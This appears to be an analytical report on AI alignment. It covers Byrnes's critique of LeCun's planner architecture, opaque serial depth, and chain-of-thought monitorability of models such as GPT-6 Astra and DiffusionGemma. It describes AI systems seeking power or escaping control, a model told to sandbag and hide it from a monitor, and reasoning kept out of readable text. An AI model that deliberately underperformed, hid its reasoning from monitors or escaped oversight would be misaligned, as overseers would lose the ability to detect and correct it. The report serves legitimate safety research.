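Steven Byrnes works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) accepts that the architecture might lead to controllable AI, but only if someone works out what to put in the intrinsic cost. LeCun makes a few brief suggestions, and Byrnes argues that a capable system built on them would try to escape human control.

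LeCun's suggestions include costs for hunger and pain and a drive for curiosity. Byrnes objects that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power and less interference from others, a tendency known as instrumental convergence. If a low battery raises the system's cost and its world model predicts that people might refuse to recharge it, the planner has a reason to secure its own power supply. Leaving out these three drives would not solve the problem. The system may need curiosity to learn, and a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell also gives it a reason to acquire resources.

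LeCun also suggests social drives, such as finding people's praise rewarding and their pain unpleasant. Byrnes tries to imagine how a developer would program them. People could rate frames from a robot's camera on questions such as whether anyone nearby is happy or in pain. The developer would train a network to predict these ratings, freeze it, and put it in the intrinsic cost. Such a network might give an excellent score to a room of people strapped to beds and kept on heroin, who thank the machine for continuing to supply it.

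The system might also discover that films of happy people raise the score, and then that certain strange textures raise it further. Freezing the network doesn't prevent this, because the problem is how the network responds to images unlike those it was trained on. The critic has a similar weakness. A system that can invent new technology will consider plans unlike anything in its past, and its search will favour those whose cost the critic underestimates.

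Byrnes admits he had to guess at the implementation. In LeCun's paper, the cost module receives representations from the perception module and the world model, not raw video. If these leave out texture, the trick with the films might not work. But the perception module is learned, and further training can change what its vectors mean. If the guardrail reads the distance to the nearest person from one number in a vector, and retraining moves that information elsewhere, the unchanged guardrail will measure something else. Freezing perception too would prevent this but make it harder for the system to learn to recognise new things.

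The heroin example assumes a system far more capable than a café robot. Designers could test a café robot, find most of its mistakes and correct them. Byrnes's objection grows stronger as systems become more capable, because they can then carry out plans that nobody has tested. The objection also applies to language models trained with a learned reward, which can find answers that score well for the wrong reasons. Byrnes therefore gives good reason to doubt that LeCun's architecture solves the alignment problem, but doesn't show that it is more dangerous than the alternatives.

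A reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, suggests changes to the architecture that might meet his objections. It also argues that the proposal is worth studying even if nobody builds it, as practice for finding flaws in alignment plans that AI systems may one day write. Vendrov, in *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence*, compares the architecture to a self-driving car. Engineers can understand and debug each component separately, but the interactions between components in varied surroundings require enormous amounts of testing and redundancy.

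### LeCun's answers

LeCun has long argued that people confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, and that a machine can be intelligent without that desire. This answers the fear that intelligent machines will be ambitious by nature, but Byrnes's argument doesn't assume they will be. The planner he describes seeks power only because it predicts that power will help it meet some other objective.

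In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun compares future AI systems to a staff of research assistants. He expects some of them to be better scientists than the people they work for, but says "we will still be their boss". That would be true if the built-in costs worked as intended, but the comparison gives no independent reason to think they will.

In the autumn of 2026, LeCun put more weight on engineering. Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence* (2026) reports that he told an audience in Paris that language models are too limited to lead to human-like intelligence, let alone threaten humanity. Two weeks later he discussed recent incidents involving rogue AI agents in an interview with Fortune (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he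 blamed leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain such agents. In Seoul he said that better system architecture and safety engineering could control the risk, according to 金融界.

A sandbox surrounds a model and doesn't depend on how the model works. If better sandboxes are enough, they should contain an autoregressive agent as effectively as a planner, and the choice of architecture would matter less than LeCun claims. Vendrov's comparison to a car also fits the engineering view better than control by construction, because a car becomes safe through years of testing.

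The design guarantees only that the planner will choose the plan with the lowest predicted cost among those it finds. Whether that plan is safe depends on two further premises: that designers can write down what they want, and that the learned modules stay accurate while the planner searches for low costs. LeCun's safety claim depends mostly on these premises and very little on the compounding-error argument, which, even if correct, would show that token predictors are unreliable but not that planners are controllable.

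The contrast with language models is also less sharp than LeCun suggests. Developers can have a language model write several replies and use a separate program to reject any that break a rule. That filter is explicit and replaceable too, but it checks finished text, whereas a world model would let the system evaluate the likely consequences of an action.

LeCun wants the search to take place in an abstract representation space instead of in language, so his design, like Kona, would give an overseer a score but little to read.

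### AMI Labs and the evidence so far

LeCun is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which he founded after leaving Meta. According to LLMBase's summary of a Wired article, the company has raised $1 billion and its aims include "controllable safety features". AMI has begun work in manufacturing and biomedicine. According to Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas*, co-founder Michael Rabbat told a conference in September 2026 that AMI was still at the research stage, and later said it had no plans to announce products or a timetable. He was also reluctant to discuss current projects. LeCun told Manyika that unpublished work isn't research, because scientists can fool themselves without outside scrutiny.

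The best-known test of planning with a JEPA comes from Meta. *Meta, l'IA che prevede il mondo* (2026) describes V-JEPA 2, a world model with 1.2 billion parameters trained on more than a million hours of video. Meta then trained a version called V-JEPA 2-AC on about 62 hours of robot data to predict the effects of a robot's actions. This version controlled robot arms in two laboratories where it had received no training, and completed 65% to 80% of tasks that required picking up and placing unfamiliar objects. It planned up to 30 times as fast as a system based on NVIDIA's Cosmos, a world model that predicts images.

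In October 2026, Wancong Zhang, Basile Terver, Rabbat, LeCun and Randall Balestriero published H-JEPA, which stacks several such models. The highest level predicts furthest ahead and plans towards the goal, and its predictions become subgoals for the level below. This would help limit how much prediction errors compound, since the top level needs fewer steps to reach a distant goal. It also makes control depend on another learned part, the top level's representation, because a guardrail at the top can act only on details that this representation retains.

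These results support the claim that a system can plan with learned representations. V-JEPA 2-AC's success rate measures whether the robot reached its goal, not whether it obeyed a guardrail when doing so made the task harder. The rate is also low by safety engineering standards, since between a fifth and a third of attempts failed in controlled laboratories.

Researchers could test LeCun's safety claim directly by giving a planner a task that it could finish sooner if it broke a rule. They would let it search through more and more plans, and compare the violations its world model predicted with those that occurred. If real violations stayed rare as the search grew, the claim would have experimental support. If they rose while the predicted cost kept falling, the planner would be exploiting its own model's mistakes.

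## How much unwritten reasoning each design allows

LeCun's planner would search through vectors that people can't read, and several of the language models also pass vectors from one step to the next. How much reasoning a model could do this way depends on its design, so researchers can estimate a limit before training it.

### Why long reasoning has to reach the text

In a transformer, a result from the top layer can return to the bottom layer only as a token. Attention to earlier positions doesn't change this, because it also reads only from lower layers. Suppose each of a model's 32 layers can do one step of a calculation, and the calculation has 1,000 steps, each depending on the result of the one before. The model then needs 32 passes and must write out 31 intermediate results.

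This applies only to steps that must happen in order. Adding 1,000 numbers takes 999 additions, but a network can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on, finishing in 10 rounds.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, conclude that a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently hard tasks. They distinguish this from a model's propensity to reason in text when it doesn't have to. Training could remove that propensity, but a model that needs the text would fail the task if it stopped writing it.

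Korbak and colleagues expect that people can usually understand the reasoning a model needs to write down, because models learn to use words by predicting human writing. But a model could write down the harmless part of its reasoning and keep the incriminating part in its activations. They leave open whether the most serious harms require long reasoning, but think many do, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control.

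### Opaque serial depth

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind make this argument quantitative. They rewrite the network as a circuit of simple operations, each on at most two numbers, and count the operations on the longest path. They don't count layers because designers can divide the same calculation into layers in different ways.

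Their example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero, which takes 2 operations. Each unit in the second multiplies its four inputs by weights at the same time (1 operation), adds the products in two rounds of pairs (2), and replaces a negative result with zero (1), for a total of 4. The output takes 3 because it skips the last step, so the network's total depth is 9. Adding n numbers takes about log₂ n rounds, so a wide network is only slightly deeper than a narrow one with the same number of layers.

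The depth of a function f is the longest path in the shallowest circuit that computes it:

Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (longest path in C)

The circuit's size may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters. Without this limit, an enormous lookup table, which is a shallow circuit, could replace any network. A language model's opaque serial depth is the depth of the deepest computation that runs from one state people can read, such as a token, to the next.

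Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is generally intractable, so the published figures are upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they range from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also tested a mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion parameters and got 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B by the same automatic method. They infer that mixture-of-experts models probably have less depth, but their test model also had fewer layers than Gemma 3 12B (28 compared with 48) and a much shorter context.

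The table shows how depth grows in different designs, ignoring constant factors. L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the length of the network's vectors and K the number of reasoning steps.

| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive transformer | L(log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D |
| Transformer that reasons in vectors for K steps | K · L(log T + log D) |
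| Diffusion model whose drafts people can read | Depth of one pass |
| Model with a lasting memory made of vectors | No limit from L, T or D |

A recurrent network passes its hidden state from token to token without turning it into text, so each token can lengthen the chain of unwritten computation. With 32 layers and 8,192 tokens, that chain can pass through up to 8,224 blocks of the network, compared with 32 in a transformer.

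State-space models such as Mamba largely avoid this growth because their updates are linear. If one update turns the state h into a₁h + b₁, and the next multiplies that by a₂ and adds b₂, together they turn h into a₂a₁h + (a₂b₁ + b₂). This has the same form as a single update, so a circuit can combine updates in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and reduce 8,192 updates to one in 13 rounds. Depth is measured on the shallowest equivalent circuit, so this lower figure applies even though Mamba normally runs one token at a time.

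### Redwood's stricter rule

These results depend on which states count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that choice to the researcher and suggest two ways to make it. One is to test how well someone can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the state alone. The other is to look at what training optimised the state to do.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes a more specific rule in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026). A state counts as readable only if pretraining taught the model to produce text, code, images or similar material there. It does not count if developers added outputs that had no meaning in pretraining, such as vectors, invented tokens or averages of several tokens, or if they retrained the model to use ordinary tokens as a code for another kind of data.

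Without the last condition, a developer could convert a model's vectors into long passages of text, convert the text back and claim that the model reasons in language. If the text preserved the vectors almost perfectly, the model would still be reasoning in vectors.

Training also must not send gradients from later computation back through a readable state. Otherwise, training could adjust the state in small ways to suit the next step, whether or not people could still read it. An ordinary language model meets this condition because it picks a definite token, and gradients don't pass through that choice.

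Under the rule, tokens count as readable even if reinforcement learning has made the chain of thought unintelligible. Sheffield and colleagues accept this leniency so that a developer can calculate the depth from the design and training method before training starts.

For a standard transformer they give the approximation

depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where d is the length of the vectors, S is the number of tokens in the context, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The terms with d come mostly from the sums in matrix multiplication, and the term with S comes from attention, which adds up contributions from every position. For L = 32, d = 4,096 and S = 8,192, this gives 32 × (48 + 13 + 17) = 2,496. Doubling the context adds only 32, while doubling the number of layers adds 2,496. If the model feeds vectors back to itself for 100 steps, the depth becomes 249,600.

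The two papers' figures can't be compared directly. For Gemma 3 1B, Sheffield and colleagues get 1,954, less than half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 4,490, because the circuits in Sheffield's paper can do more in each operation. Ratios between designs are more informative than the raw numbers.

Depth has grown slowly in models that reason in text. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model of this kind with a depth above 17,000. In their data, depth grows with roughly the fourth root of the number of active parameters, so a model with 16 times as many active parameters is about twice as deep. If training computation keeps growing fivefold each year, they expect depth to double every three to four years.

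### Coconut, full-bandwidth and looped transformers

Researchers have designed several transformers that can do more computation between readable states. Coconut, introduced by Meta in 2024, feeds the last layer's vector back in as the next input in place of a token. Each time it does this, it adds the depth of a full forward pass to the computation between readable states.

*Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) describes a model that writes a token at each step and also passes its hidden state to the next step. An observer sees ordinary text, but a chain of computation can run through the hidden states without appearing in that text. The model doesn't need extra passes to write a token, so this added depth requires little extra compute at inference. Three other 2026 designs, T²MLR, the Latent Recurrent Transformer and Recirculation, send a vector from a late middle layer to an early middle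 layer at the next position.

A looped transformer runs some or all of its layers several times before it produces each token. Looping through the whole network multiplies its depth by the number of loops, however long the text is, so a 60-layer model run twice is about as deep as an ordinary 120-layer one. One variant shares its attention cache between loops, so the first loop at a new token can read what the final loop computed at earlier tokens. Depth then grows with every token, as in a full-bandwidth transformer.

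### Comparing the proposals

The table applies Redwood's rule to a hypothetical version of each design built around the same 32-layer network, with a depth of 2,496 per pass. The classifications of the diffusion, looped, Coconut and full-bandwidth models come from Sheffield and colleagues, but the step counts are illustrative. Neither paper covers LLM-JEPA, energy-based models, concept models or LeCun's planner, so those rows are this report's own extensions of the rule.

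| Design | Passed between steps | Passes on the longest opaque path | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer or LLM-JEPA | Tokens | 1 | 2,496 |
| LLaDA, any number of steps | Tokens and masks | 1 | 2,496 |
| Looped transformer, 4 loops | Vectors within a token, then a token | 4 | 9,984 |
| DiffusionGemma, 12 steps per canvas | Tokens and vectors | 12 | 30,000 |
| Energy-Based Transformer, 10 gradient steps per token | Candidate distribution, then a token | 20 | 50,000 |
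| Coconut, 100 steps | Vectors | 100 | 250,000 |
| LeCun's planner, 30 predicted states, 10 rounds of adjustment | Vectors | 600 | 1.5 million |
| Large Concept Model, 100 sentences | Sentence vectors | 4,000 | 10 million |
| Full-bandwidth transformer, 8,192 tokens | Tokens and vectors | 8,192 | 20 million |

LLaDA has the same depth as an ordinary transformer because each step starts again from partly masked text that anyone can read. This conclusion appears in both papers.

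They disagree about diffusion models that also pass vectors. Sheffield and colleagues count every denoising step of a continuous diffusion model towards its depth, because people don't read noisy embeddings. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the intermediate states of text diffusion models more readable than the chain of thought of a model trained with reinforcement learning, because developers train each denoising step directly to reproduce human text or its embeddings, and for nothing else. They add that this argument would no longer hold if training ran several steps before scoring the result, because the model would then also learn to put whatever helps the later drafts into the early ones.

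DiffusionGemma is hard to classify under this reasoning. Its vectors come from weighted averages of token embeddings. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard such averages as readable when they appear in a chain of thought and training has not changed, but Sheffield and colleagues count them as opaque. DiffusionGemma's second training stage also rewarded answers that took many steps to write, which weakens the argument that its drafts are trained only to resemble text. Engels and colleagues, who measured the model's depth in an audit, argue that people can often interpret the vectors. Even if all of them are opaque, DiffusionGemma passes only tokens from a finished canvas to the next, so its depth stops growing after at most 48 steps.

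The Large Concept Model has no such limit. It takes 40 denoising steps per sentence and feeds each predicted vector back into the network, so 100 sentences make a chain of 4,000 passes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' approach might reduce the count to a single pass, because the model learns to imitate the vectors of real sentences and the SONAR encoder learned those vectors from human text. The count therefore differs by a factor of 4,000 depending on how the sentence vectors are classified. If the program decoded each sentence and encoded the text again, the chain would restart at every sentence under either classification, leaving about 40 passes plus the encoder and decoder.

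An Energy-Based Transformer makes a forward and a backward pass through the network for every gradient step, so 10 steps have about the depth of 20 passes. It then picks a token and starts the next search from noise, so this depth does not grow with the text. An observer could list the most likely words in the candidate distribution after every step, but training sends gradients through the whole descent, so the intermediate candidates count as opaque under Redwood's rule. The closest case that Sheffield and colleagues discuss is test-time training, in which a model updates its own weights while answering. They count these updates towards depth too, although they consider many such methods less worrying than Coconut.

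LeCun's planner needs 30 passes through the world model to predict 30 successive states, and about 30 more to compute the gradient of the cost function back through those predictions. Ten rounds of this take about 600 passes before the system acts.

### What depth does not measure

Depth is a property of the design, so a network with random weights is as deep as one of the same design that can plan. A deep path is also not necessarily used for reasoning. The open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs a normalisation procedure twice in each of its 61 layers, which adds about 12,200 to its depth, although each run involves only 16 numbers and no learned parameters. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition of depth.

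A shallow design's reasoning can also be hard to follow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a diffusion model whose draft contains "The answer is 8" at one step and "The answer is 7" at the next. Both drafts are readable, but neither explains the change. An autoregressive model that changed its answer in its chain of thought would often write out a reason, because it learned from text by people who do. Sheffield and colleagues also suspect that models such as LLaDA reason less legibly than autoregressive ones, despite having similar depth. They consider a stricter rule under which a model could produce only a few tokens per pass, but leave it out of their main definition.

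### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses "recurrent depth", another name for looping. A looped transformer does more computation before each token, but it still writes a token after each set of loops. Fortune (2026) wrote that, because of the looping, part of the model's chain of thought was no longer in natural language, but that would be true of Coconut rather than a looped transformer. According to Fortune, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues accused The Information of causing undue alarm and said OpenAI had limited how much the model loops.

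*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Pachocki as saying that the depth of Astra's computation graph is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If so, Astra can't be reasoning in vectors over hundreds of tokens, because that would multiply its depth by hundreds. But Pachocki doesn't specify how OpenAI measured depth, and outsiders can't check the ratio because GPT-4's design is secret. Sheffield and colleagues recommend comparing against a model whose design is public.

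GPT-4 also dates from 2023, so it may not be the most useful baseline. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or slightly shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessor. At the recent rate of growth, depth would take three to four years just to double.

OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that monitors reading only the chain of thought were less accurate with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. The main reason is that Astra writes shorter chains, some of them empty. The gap largely closed when OpenAI compared chains of equal length, but it remained in two of the tests. Astra is also much better at following instructions about how to write its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In chains of about 1,000 tokens, it complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for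 Sol.

The UK AI Security Institute measured how well the models solve competition mathematics without writing any reasoning. It estimated that Astra solves half of the problems that take people 30.9 minutes, and Sol solves half of those that take 3.6 minutes. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

The cause is still in dispute. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. The Stack, a technology news site, reports this as a claim about monitorability in general, but OpenAI's sentence mentions only control. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gives three reasons, none of them looping, why OpenAI can rely less on monitoring the chain of thought: models increasingly mix reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, they have become better at manipulating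 their own reasoning, and better pretraining has made them more capable without written reasoning.

Extra loops could also make a model more capable without written reasoning, so the institute's result fits either explanation. Sheffield and colleagues say that the cause is unclear but that greater depth could be a significant part of it. A comparison of looped and unlooped models trained on the same data would help separate the two effects, but OpenAI has not published one.

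OpenAI's tests of deliberate concealment fit the argument of Korbak and colleagues. When OpenAI told Astra to answer multiple-choice questions badly and hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading its chain of thought caught it less than 11% of the time, compared with nearly always for Sol. Such questions need little written reasoning. In another test, Astra had to solve a mathematics problem secretly while writing software. OpenAI chose problems that normally took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, and a monitor with access to all its writing and actions caught it every time. Astra still has to write out long reasoning, where a monitor can see it, but it can now do some nontrivial tasks without writing.

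## Google DeepMind's transparency audit of DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth depends on whether people can read the vectors it passes from one denoising step to the next. Google DeepMind researchers tested this in an audit published in June 2026. They also measured how useful the model's output is to a monitor and studied how the model builds up text.

Some people were already pessimistic about the transparency of diffusion models a year earlier, when Google published *Gemini Diffusion is our new experimental research model* (May 2025). In the online forum thread *Gemini Diffusion watch this space*, one user repeated a remark by Peter Barnett, an AI safety researcher, that there was no clear way to get a faithful chain of thought from a diffusion model. The user compared the way these models revise their drafts to "neuralese", or reasoning in vectors that people can't read.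 Of those who disagreed, one argued that diffusion models are in practice autoregressive when they write anything long, and another hoped that a model with a well-organised latent space would be easier to interpret than an ordinary transformer. Outsiders couldn't settle the question because they didn't have Gemini Diffusion's weights.

### Snapshots and the process between them

Engels and colleagues divide transparency into two parts. Variable transparency is whether people can understand snapshots of a model's computation, such as the draft after each denoising step. Algorithmic transparency is whether they can use the snapshots to reconstruct how the model reached its output. A model can have variable transparency without algorithmic transparency if, for example, people can read two drafts with different answers but can't tell which other words caused the answer to change.

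In an autoregressive model, understanding the snapshots helps greatly in understanding the process, because the model produces words in the order they appear and each token can depend only on earlier ones. A passage of 256 tokens has 32,640 pairs in which one token could have influenced another. In a DiffusionGemma canvas of the same length, every position can influence every position in the next draft, so a single denoising step has 65,536 possible links, and a typical canvas takes about 12 steps.

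### Depth under two assumptions

Engels and colleagues calculated upper bounds on depth for a context of 256,000 tokens. The bound is 21,235 for Gemma 4. If people can read only the finished canvas, DiffusionGemma's bound is 608,016, or 28.6 times Gemma 4's. If they can also read what passes between steps, the count restarts at every step and the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma 4's.

The larger figure assumes the model uses all 48 steps the sampler allows. It usually stops after 12 to 16, which would make it roughly seven to ten times as deep as Gemma 4. The software that calculates the bounds also counts a sorting operation that mixture-of-experts models perform only for efficiency. This is probably why Gemma 4's 26-billion-parameter model appears deeper than the 31-billion-parameter one, whose bound is 13,750. The ratios are therefore approximate, but these details are far too small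 to explain the difference between 28.6 and 1.1, which depends almost entirely on whether the states between steps are readable.

### Reducing the vectors to a few tokens

People can read the tokens that pass between steps, but not the self-conditioning vectors. Each vector comes from an average of embeddings over the whole vocabulary, so it could carry information in the tiny probabilities of thousands of tokens that no observer would think to check.

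To find out whether the model needs this information, Engels and colleagues removed it. In one version of the experiment they kept only the k most likely tokens at each position, and in another they kept every token with a probability above a threshold p. The retained tokens kept their exact probabilities, and the program spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose a position has "York" at 0.50 and "Angeles" at 0.46, with the last 0.04 scattered over other tokens. With a threshold of 0.03, the average becomes

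S′ = 0.50 · e(York) + 0.46 · e(Angeles) + 0.04 · ē

where e is a token's embedding and ē is the average embedding of all the other tokens. Any pattern in how the last 0.04 was distributed is gone.

The researchers made this cut at every position and every step, then tested the model on programming, competition mathematics and graduate-level science. The model performed as well with only the top 8 tokens, or only the tokens above 3% probability, as with the full vectors. Stricter cuts tended to lower its scores. Spreading the leftover probability evenly produces vectors unlike those the model saw in training, so the experiment may exaggerate how much the model depends on what was removed.

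This is good evidence that DiffusionGemma doesn't need hidden detail in its vectors to solve such problems. A developer could leave the cut in place when the model is in use, so that the detail never reaches the next step. But the result is an average over benchmarks, and Engels and colleagues say it is an open question whether the cut fails on particular problems. The retained probabilities are also exact numbers, so they could carry information that a list of words would not show.

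### What the retained tokens stand for

A short list of tokens helps an overseer only if the tokens make sense. Engels and colleagues ran DiffusionGemma on 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The model generated up to four canvases per prompt, always with 48 steps, and the researchers compared the tokens kept at each step with the finished text.

A token counted as interpretable if it matched a final token within ten positions of its own, or if it was among the 50 tokens most similar to one of those final tokens. With the 3% threshold, more than 85% of the tokens met this standard even in the first steps. Most of what the model passes forward is therefore a prediction of its final text.

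The conditions are lenient, but they accept at most 51 tokens for each of 21 positions, or 1,071 in total, which is about 0.4% of the vocabulary. A token chosen at random would rarely qualify, although a very common one, such as a comma, often would.

Keeping the top 8 tokens left many that fitted no category, especially in late steps. By then the model often gives one token almost all the probability, so the other seven are probably noise. Engels and colleagues say they can't rule out that these tokens carry hidden reasoning. The 3% threshold removes most of them without reducing performance, so the model at least doesn't need them for the benchmark tasks.

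The method shows that a "7" in an early draft resembles a "7" in the finished text, but it doesn't show whether the model used the early "7" in the meantime to work out something else. The prompts were also ordinary chat requests, which may involve less reasoning than the problems an overseer worries about.

### Can a monitor use the output?

The next experiment tested the finished text instead of the vectors. In 2025, Guan and colleagues had published monitorability tests, in which a second model, the monitor, reads a response and tries to infer something about how the first model produced it. There are three kinds. In an intervention test, researchers change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether the change affected the model's reasoning. A process test uses problems that can't be solved without a known step, such as applying a certain theorem, and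 the monitor looks for that step. An outcome test uses cases where the result reveals what the model did. For example, if code passes the tests for an impossible programming task, the model must have cheated, and the monitor looks for signs of cheating.

The score multiplies the share of positive cases the monitor catches by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. Engels and colleagues found that DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 had similar scores. DiffusionGemma's chains of thought were shorter on every test, and longer ones are generally easier to monitor, so its result is slightly better than it looks.

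However, only half of the 12 tests allowed a comparison.

| Kind | Test | Compared? |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Hint added to competition mathematics questions | No |
| Intervention | Hint added to science and mathematics questions | Yes |
| Intervention | Hint added to graduate-level science questions | Yes |
| Intervention | The same hint in code | Yes |
| Intervention | Advice that may depend on the user's demographic details | No |
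| Intervention | Ethical dispute presented as the user's own | No |
| Intervention | Ethical dispute in which the user takes the narrator's side | No |
| Intervention | Ethical dispute in which the user blames the narrator | Yes |
| Intervention | Threat to delete the model if it shows dangerous knowledge | No |
| Process | Theorem needed for a mathematics problem | Yes |
| Process | Theorem needed for a physics problem | Yes |
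| Outcome | Question about a chart that the researchers have removed | No |

The researchers left out five intervention tests because at least one of the two models barely reacted to the change in the prompt. They left out the outcome test because DiffusionGemma never pretended to have seen the missing chart. These exclusions were sound, since a monitor can't detect behaviour that doesn't occur, but they removed the two tests most directly about deception, one on deliberately wrong answers and one on lying about a failed task. The similar scores therefore apply to models that mostly weren't trying to hide anything.

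### How a canvas takes shape

Despite DiffusionGemma's good scores, Engels and colleagues suspect that it sometimes reasons in ways its output doesn't reveal. They looked for examples by following its predictions through individual canvases. These case studies show what the model can do, but not how often it does so.

The first concerns the length of a response. After a single step on the prompt "Explain how photosynthesis works, in 2 sentences", the model was almost certain that every position after the 55th would be empty, although it was still unsure of most of the words. The finished answer had 50 tokens. If pᵢ is the probability that position i is empty, the model's estimate of the length is

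expected length = Σ (1 − pᵢ)

For instance, 50 positions that are certainly full and 10 that each have a 50% chance of being empty give an expected length of 55. When the researchers asked for different numbers of sentences, this estimate followed the true length closely after one step and almost perfectly by step 2. An overseer who reads only the answer can't tell whether the model stopped because it had finished its argument or because it had already reserved a set amount of space. The difference hardly matters in this example, but it would if the model also fixed the length of its reasoning before determining how hard a problem was.

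In another example, the model had to count the square numbers between 400 and 800, giving its answer before its reasoning. At step 4 its most likely answer was 9, which is the count if 400 is included. Over the next three steps it worked out the square roots of the two limits and changed the answer to 8, which is correct. In an autoregressive model, reasoning that comes after the answer can't have influenced it, but here it did, so an overseer can't tell from an explanation's position whether it influenced the answer. The finished text also doesn't show the earlier answer of 9.

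The model sometimes fails to correct an early answer because it settles on that answer and the words around it before the reasoning is complete, particularly if a correction would shift all the following words by one position. The final text may then contain a wrong answer next to reasoning that the model wrote around it.

When asked for a Python function, DiffusionGemma tended to write the name and overall structure first, then the main loop, and finally the variables and comments that appear earlier in the function. The model added comments at the top after determining what the code would do, so a reviewer could mistake them for a statement of the original intention.

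#### Several possibilities at once

The model can sometimes predict a word before it can predict the word's exact position. In a function that checks whether brackets are balanced, the word "bracket" had some probability at many neighbouring positions before it settled into its final places. Engels and colleagues call this token smearing. If "bracket" had a probability of 0.2 at each of five positions, drawing all five tokens independently would produce no "bracket" 33% of the time and more than one 26% of the time. The sampler rejects these uncertain positions, but the vectors preserve the information that the word belongs somewhere nearby. Smearing did not occur when the model had to continue a Collatz sequence, in which each number depends on the one before and the model can't predict far ahead.

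A whole sequence can also be smeared. At step 3 of the square-number problem, the model gave about equal probability to a one-digit answer and a two-digit answer, most likely 12. The two-digit answer would shift every later word by one token, so the model's predictions mixed two versions of the sentence. By step 4 the model had settled on the one-digit answer. An overseer who sees only the finished answer can't learn about the rejected version.

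The intermediate predictions are hard to interpret even with access to them, because they list the options for each position separately. If the candidates are "New York" and "Los Angeles", for example, the lists don't show whether "New" goes with "York" or "Angeles". Engels and colleagues find this somewhat concerning, since a model could develop several lines of thought at once and write down only one. In the cases they found, though, the alternatives differed in spacing, and they saw no convincing example of two sequences with quite different meanings.

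#### A number that disappears

The last case study matters most to an overseer. The researchers asked the model for a sequence in which each number is computed from earlier ones, as in the Fibonacci sequence, and told it to replace any final digit 3 with the word "Gold". In a sequence that runs 5, 8, 13, 21, the third number would appear as "1Gold", but the model needs 13 to compute 21. DiffusionGemma often wrote the 3 first, used it to compute the numbers that followed, and replaced it with "Gold" once those numbers had settled. Sometimes it failed to replace the 3.

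The 3 was therefore a necessary step in the calculation, but it is missing from the final text. An overseer could easily infer it here from the instructions. In a different task, the missing step might be a consideration that the model took into account and then overwrote. The 3 was plainly visible in the drafts while it was in use, so reading the drafts would reveal such a step even though the output would not.

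### How often the order departs from left to right

Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, measured how far the model departs from left-to-right writing. They recorded when the sampler first accepted each token in 600 responses to six kinds of prompt, then calculated Kendall's τ, which is 1 if tokens are accepted strictly from left to right and 0 if the order is unrelated to their position. τ was between 0.43 and 0.60 for mathematics, code, factual questions and open-ended requests. It was −0.04 for JSON, a rigid data format whose brackets and labels are predictable from the start.

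DiffusionGemma therefore tends to write from left to right, but not strictly. The tendency is stronger over longer stretches. When Asaria and colleagues grouped the mathematics answers into blocks of 64 tokens, τ rose to 0.91. The sampler often accepts 13 to 26 tokens at once, so the order within a batch is unknown. In 380 of the 600 responses, the sampler also withdrew at least one token it had accepted earlier, so a draft that looks settled may still change.

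The same recordings suggest that an overseer could use the intermediate states to judge which answers are likely to be correct on some tasks. When answers to school mathematics problems were ranked by the model's confidence in accepting them, the top third were all correct, compared with 62% of the bottom third. On factual questions, confidence did not predict accuracy.

The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* cites both studies as evidence that readable intermediate states preserve "the model's algorithmic transparency". This overstates the studies' findings. Asaria and colleagues measured token order and did not examine the vectors. Engels, McDougall and colleagues write in a summary of the audit that they still consider DiffusionGemma less algorithmically transparent than comparable autoregressive models. Their reassuring results concern the snapshots and the monitor's scores.

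### The follow-up of August 2026

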